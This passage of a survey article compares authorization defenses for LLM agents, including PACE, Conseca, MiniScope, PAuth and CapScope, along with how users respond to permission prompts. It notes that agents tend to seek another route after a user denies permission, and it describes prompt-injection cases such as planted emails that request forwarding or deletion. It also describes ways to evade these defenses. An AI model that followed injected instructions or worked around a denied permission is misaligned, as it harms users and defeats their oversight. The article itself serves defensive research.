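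| Parts in use | AgentDojo, attack success | AgentDojo, tasks completed | AgentDyn, attack success | AgentDyn, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Path check only | 0.0% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Authority check only | 0.0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Complete system | 0.0% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 33.3% |

The path check stopped every attack in these two benchmarks, but it also stopped most or all of the useful work. On AgentDyn, it proposed a cut in 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls, and PACE never made any of these cuts by editing an argument. The agent completed tasks because the authority check restored blocked calls. That check also uses the records of where values came from, so tracking is still useful, but the records must be compared with a statement of what the user wanted.

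PACE reduced task completion by at most three percentage points on the full benchmarks, but it halved the number of completed tasks on this AgentDyn subset.

In another test, an automated search looked for attacks that could get past PACE. It succeeded in 21 of 30 cases without PACE and in none with it, although with only 30 cases, the true success rate with PACE could still be as high as 11.4%. All 30 attacks had goals outside the authority implied by the user's request, so the test doesn't cover attacks with goals inside that authority, which Li and colleagues acknowledge are possible. A model can also paraphrase or translate a secret so that PACE no longer recognizes it, and a tool can make outside calls that its description omits.

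### A list written in advance

Like every other system here, PACE needs a source of authority. *AC4A* (2026), a framework that attaches permissions to resources such as calendars, is designed to enforce whatever permissions it receives without deciding what they should be.

The simplest approach is for a developer to choose an agent's tools once. According to Noyan, companies typically give an agent every tool its role might need, for every task it performs. Models with this much choice don't reliably pick the least powerful tool that is sufficient. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

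Large companies also grant more than their products use. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) compared the permissions requested by nine ChatGPT and Claude connectors with the least that their tools required, and found that six requested too much. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested access to 50 operations when 32 were enough. Its interface advertised only reading mail, but its permissions also let it change and delete mail. The companies may have changed these connectors since.

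### Policies generated from the task

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, in which a language model writes a new policy for each request before the agent starts work. The model receives the request, the tools' documentation and whatever information the developer trusts, such as the firm's email addresses and folder names. It doesn't receive the contents of emails, so an instruction injected there can't influence the policy. Ordinary code then enforces the policy.

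In one example, Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent send mail only from Alice, to work addresses, with "urgent" in the subject line, and forbids it from deleting mail. Each rule comes with a written reason so a person can check it.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 tasks involving files and email. They also planted an email containing a request to forward messages about security vulnerabilities.

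| Policy | Tasks completed, average of five runs | Stopped inappropriate forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 of 20 | No |
| Fixed, allows everything except deletion | 12.2 of 20 | No |
| Fixed, forbids all changes | 0.0 of 20 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 of 20 | Yes |

Conseca allowed the forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails, which is arguably what the user wanted. The agent completed 12 tasks with Conseca and 14 without it, partly because the policy blocked unnecessary steps, such as creating an empty file before writing to it, and the agent couldn't find another way to proceed. This was a small test of an early prototype with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google has long since replaced.

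Tsai and Bagdasarian call two limitations fundamental. The policy is only as good as the model's understanding of what the user wants, and a model that can't read untrusted text can't predict actions that depend on it. If the employee types "pay everything due this week", Conseca would have to write the policy without reading the bills.

MiniScope starts from the agent's plan instead. It takes the OAuth scopes that a service already offers and ranks one above another if it permits everything the other does and more. A solver then finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers every call in the plan:

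minimize Σ cost(v) × x(v)

Here x(v) is 1 if the solver chooses scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(v) is the number of operations that the scope permits. Suppose a plan needs two calls. One broad scope covers both calls and permits 12 operations, while two narrow scopes cover one call each and permit 3 and 4 operations. The solver picks the two narrow scopes because their total is 7 rather than 12.

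A count of operations doesn't measure how much harm each could do, since one operation might read a calendar and another might delete it. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) also points out that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether there is only one best answer.

MiniScope adds only 1–6% to the agent's running time. When Zhu and colleagues used language models instead of the solver, proprietary models found the least set of permissions 70–83% of the time and open models 20–34%.

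But MiniScope finds the least authority that the agent's plan needs, and the plan may already include an attacker's instruction. In the paper's example, the user asks the agent to reply to an email about a film night, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan. MiniScope then prompts the user for permission to send and delete mail, and the user has to notice that deletion wasn't part of the request. If the user had already granted that permission, there would be no prompt. MiniScope also doesn't stop an attack that changes only the recipient of a permitted email.

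Zhu and colleagues could make the permissions finer, such as by limiting Slack messages to one channel, but they chose coarse ones to avoid overwhelming users. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18–60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. At those rates, someone who made 10 requests a day would see 9 to 30 prompts in a five-day week.

### What people do with permission prompts

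Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users accept 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requested commands are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't show that people are careless.

In a test with dangerous commands, people blocked only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, according to Hyrax, a blog that summarized Anthropic's data in August 2026. Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate didn't fall over time. Anthropic used the results to justify making the classifier the default for most plans, so it had an interest in the outcome.

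Other studies have had similar results. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt lacked information users needed. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could contain any code.

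Offering users better options can lead them to grant narrower permissions. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested ConLeash, which lets users set boundaries such as sending email only to addresses at one company. The 16 participants chose limited permissions 46.3% of the time, 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts. Before the test, three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. The study is small, and a limited permission can still be the wrong one.

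Another option is to ask the user less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems in which the user approves a whole plan once. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts. They probably read plans more carefully, but they may also reject a plan because it's a poor solution rather than because it's unsafe.

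Refusing a command accomplishes little if the agent still has the authority to get the same result with a different one. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents tend to look for another way after a user denies permission. A sandbox would prevent this, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability.

### The powerbox

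Capability systems have an older way to involve the user without asking for approval. *The Powerbox* (NowhereMan, 2006), a short note on the GNU project's website, describes a program that starts with access to almost nothing. When the user wants to open a file, a dialog outside the program shows the available files. The user picks one, and the dialog gives the program a capability for it. The user has to choose the file anyway, so granting permission takes no extra step.

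The program must not be able to operate the dialog itself, as the documentation of capOS, a capability-based operating system, states explicitly. Web browsers have a similar restriction. Microsoft's *Allow file or directory picker APIs to be called* explains that a website can normally open a file picker only after the user interacts with the page, such as by clicking a button. Administrators can waive this requirement for particular sites.

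The payment tool bound to one supplier worked in much the same way, since the employee had already picked the supplier in the accounting program. For "pay everything due this week", the host could list the bills and let the employee tick the ones to pay, granting thirty references on one screen. But if the assistant ticks the boxes first and the employee only presses "OK", the screen becomes another approval prompt.

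The powerbox suits an agent less well when the user doesn't know which resource the task needs. An employee who asks the assistant to find the contract with a particular warranty can't pick the file and would have to grant access to the whole folder. The accounts of the powerbox describe how it works but don't measure how often people choose wrongly or how many of an agent's tasks it suits.

### The case for checking every call

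A supporter of policy gates could argue that most of this effort is unnecessary. A rule that allows payments only to the paper supplier's account gives the same protection as an object that pays only that account, and the firm doesn't have to build an object for each supplier. A gate also checks calls to different tools, so it can refuse to send outside email once the agent has read the payroll. The mailbox object can't apply that rule because it has no record of calls to the payroll object.

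*Beyond OAuth* (2026) presents PAuth, a strong version of this approach. It derives permission from the user's request for a particular operation with particular arguments, then checks each call with fixed code. It works with existing tools. In the paper's tests on AgentDojo and a separate deployment of the agent OpenClaw, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call.

These results show that a gate can be as narrow as a reference if it gets the right permissions, but deriving those permissions is the harder part. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that it can be unclear how to divide a request into permissions, and that a manipulated prompt may include requests for more than the user intended. It recommends that researchers also measure wrongful refusals and the burden on users, which attack benchmarks often leave out.

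The argument for checking calls is convincing when there is a single agent and all its calls pass through one gate. If the gate blocks calls by default, that limits the damage from a missing rule. Objects take more work to build, and with either approach someone still has to decide what the agent may do.

### When one agent hands work to another

The object-capability reply is stronger when several agents are involved. Suppose the firm's assistant hires another company's bookkeeping agent to pay the paper supplier. The firm's gate can check its own assistant's calls, but the bookkeeper's calls may never pass through it. Without references, somebody would have to give the bookkeeper an identity at the bank, write rules for this job and remove them afterwards. With references, the assistant can wrap its payment object in a new one that allows a single payment of up to 1,840, and pass that to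 the bookkeeper.

The bookkeeper probably works for other firms too. If its gate lets it pay from any client's account, one client can request a payment and name another client's account, which puts the bookkeeper in the same position as Hardy's compiler. If each client has to supply a payment object for its own account, a dishonest client has no object for anyone else's.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies this approach to coding agents in a system called CapScope. The host sets a ceiling on permissions for the whole task before any model reads the project's files. When the main agent delegates a subtask, it describes the subtask and requests permissions for it in the same call, and those permissions must stay under the ceiling. An instruction hidden in a file may still lead the main agent to pass on more permissions than the subtask needs, but it can't raise the ceiling.

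Gates can also handle some delegation. PACE checks that delegated authority doesn't grow, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao let a policy's author specify which types of agent may pass authority to which others. This works within a company where one person or team knows all the agents. Between companies, nobody can write the whole policy, so a reference that the recipient can narrow and pass on has an advantage. To use such references, the companies need a common format and servers that accept them.
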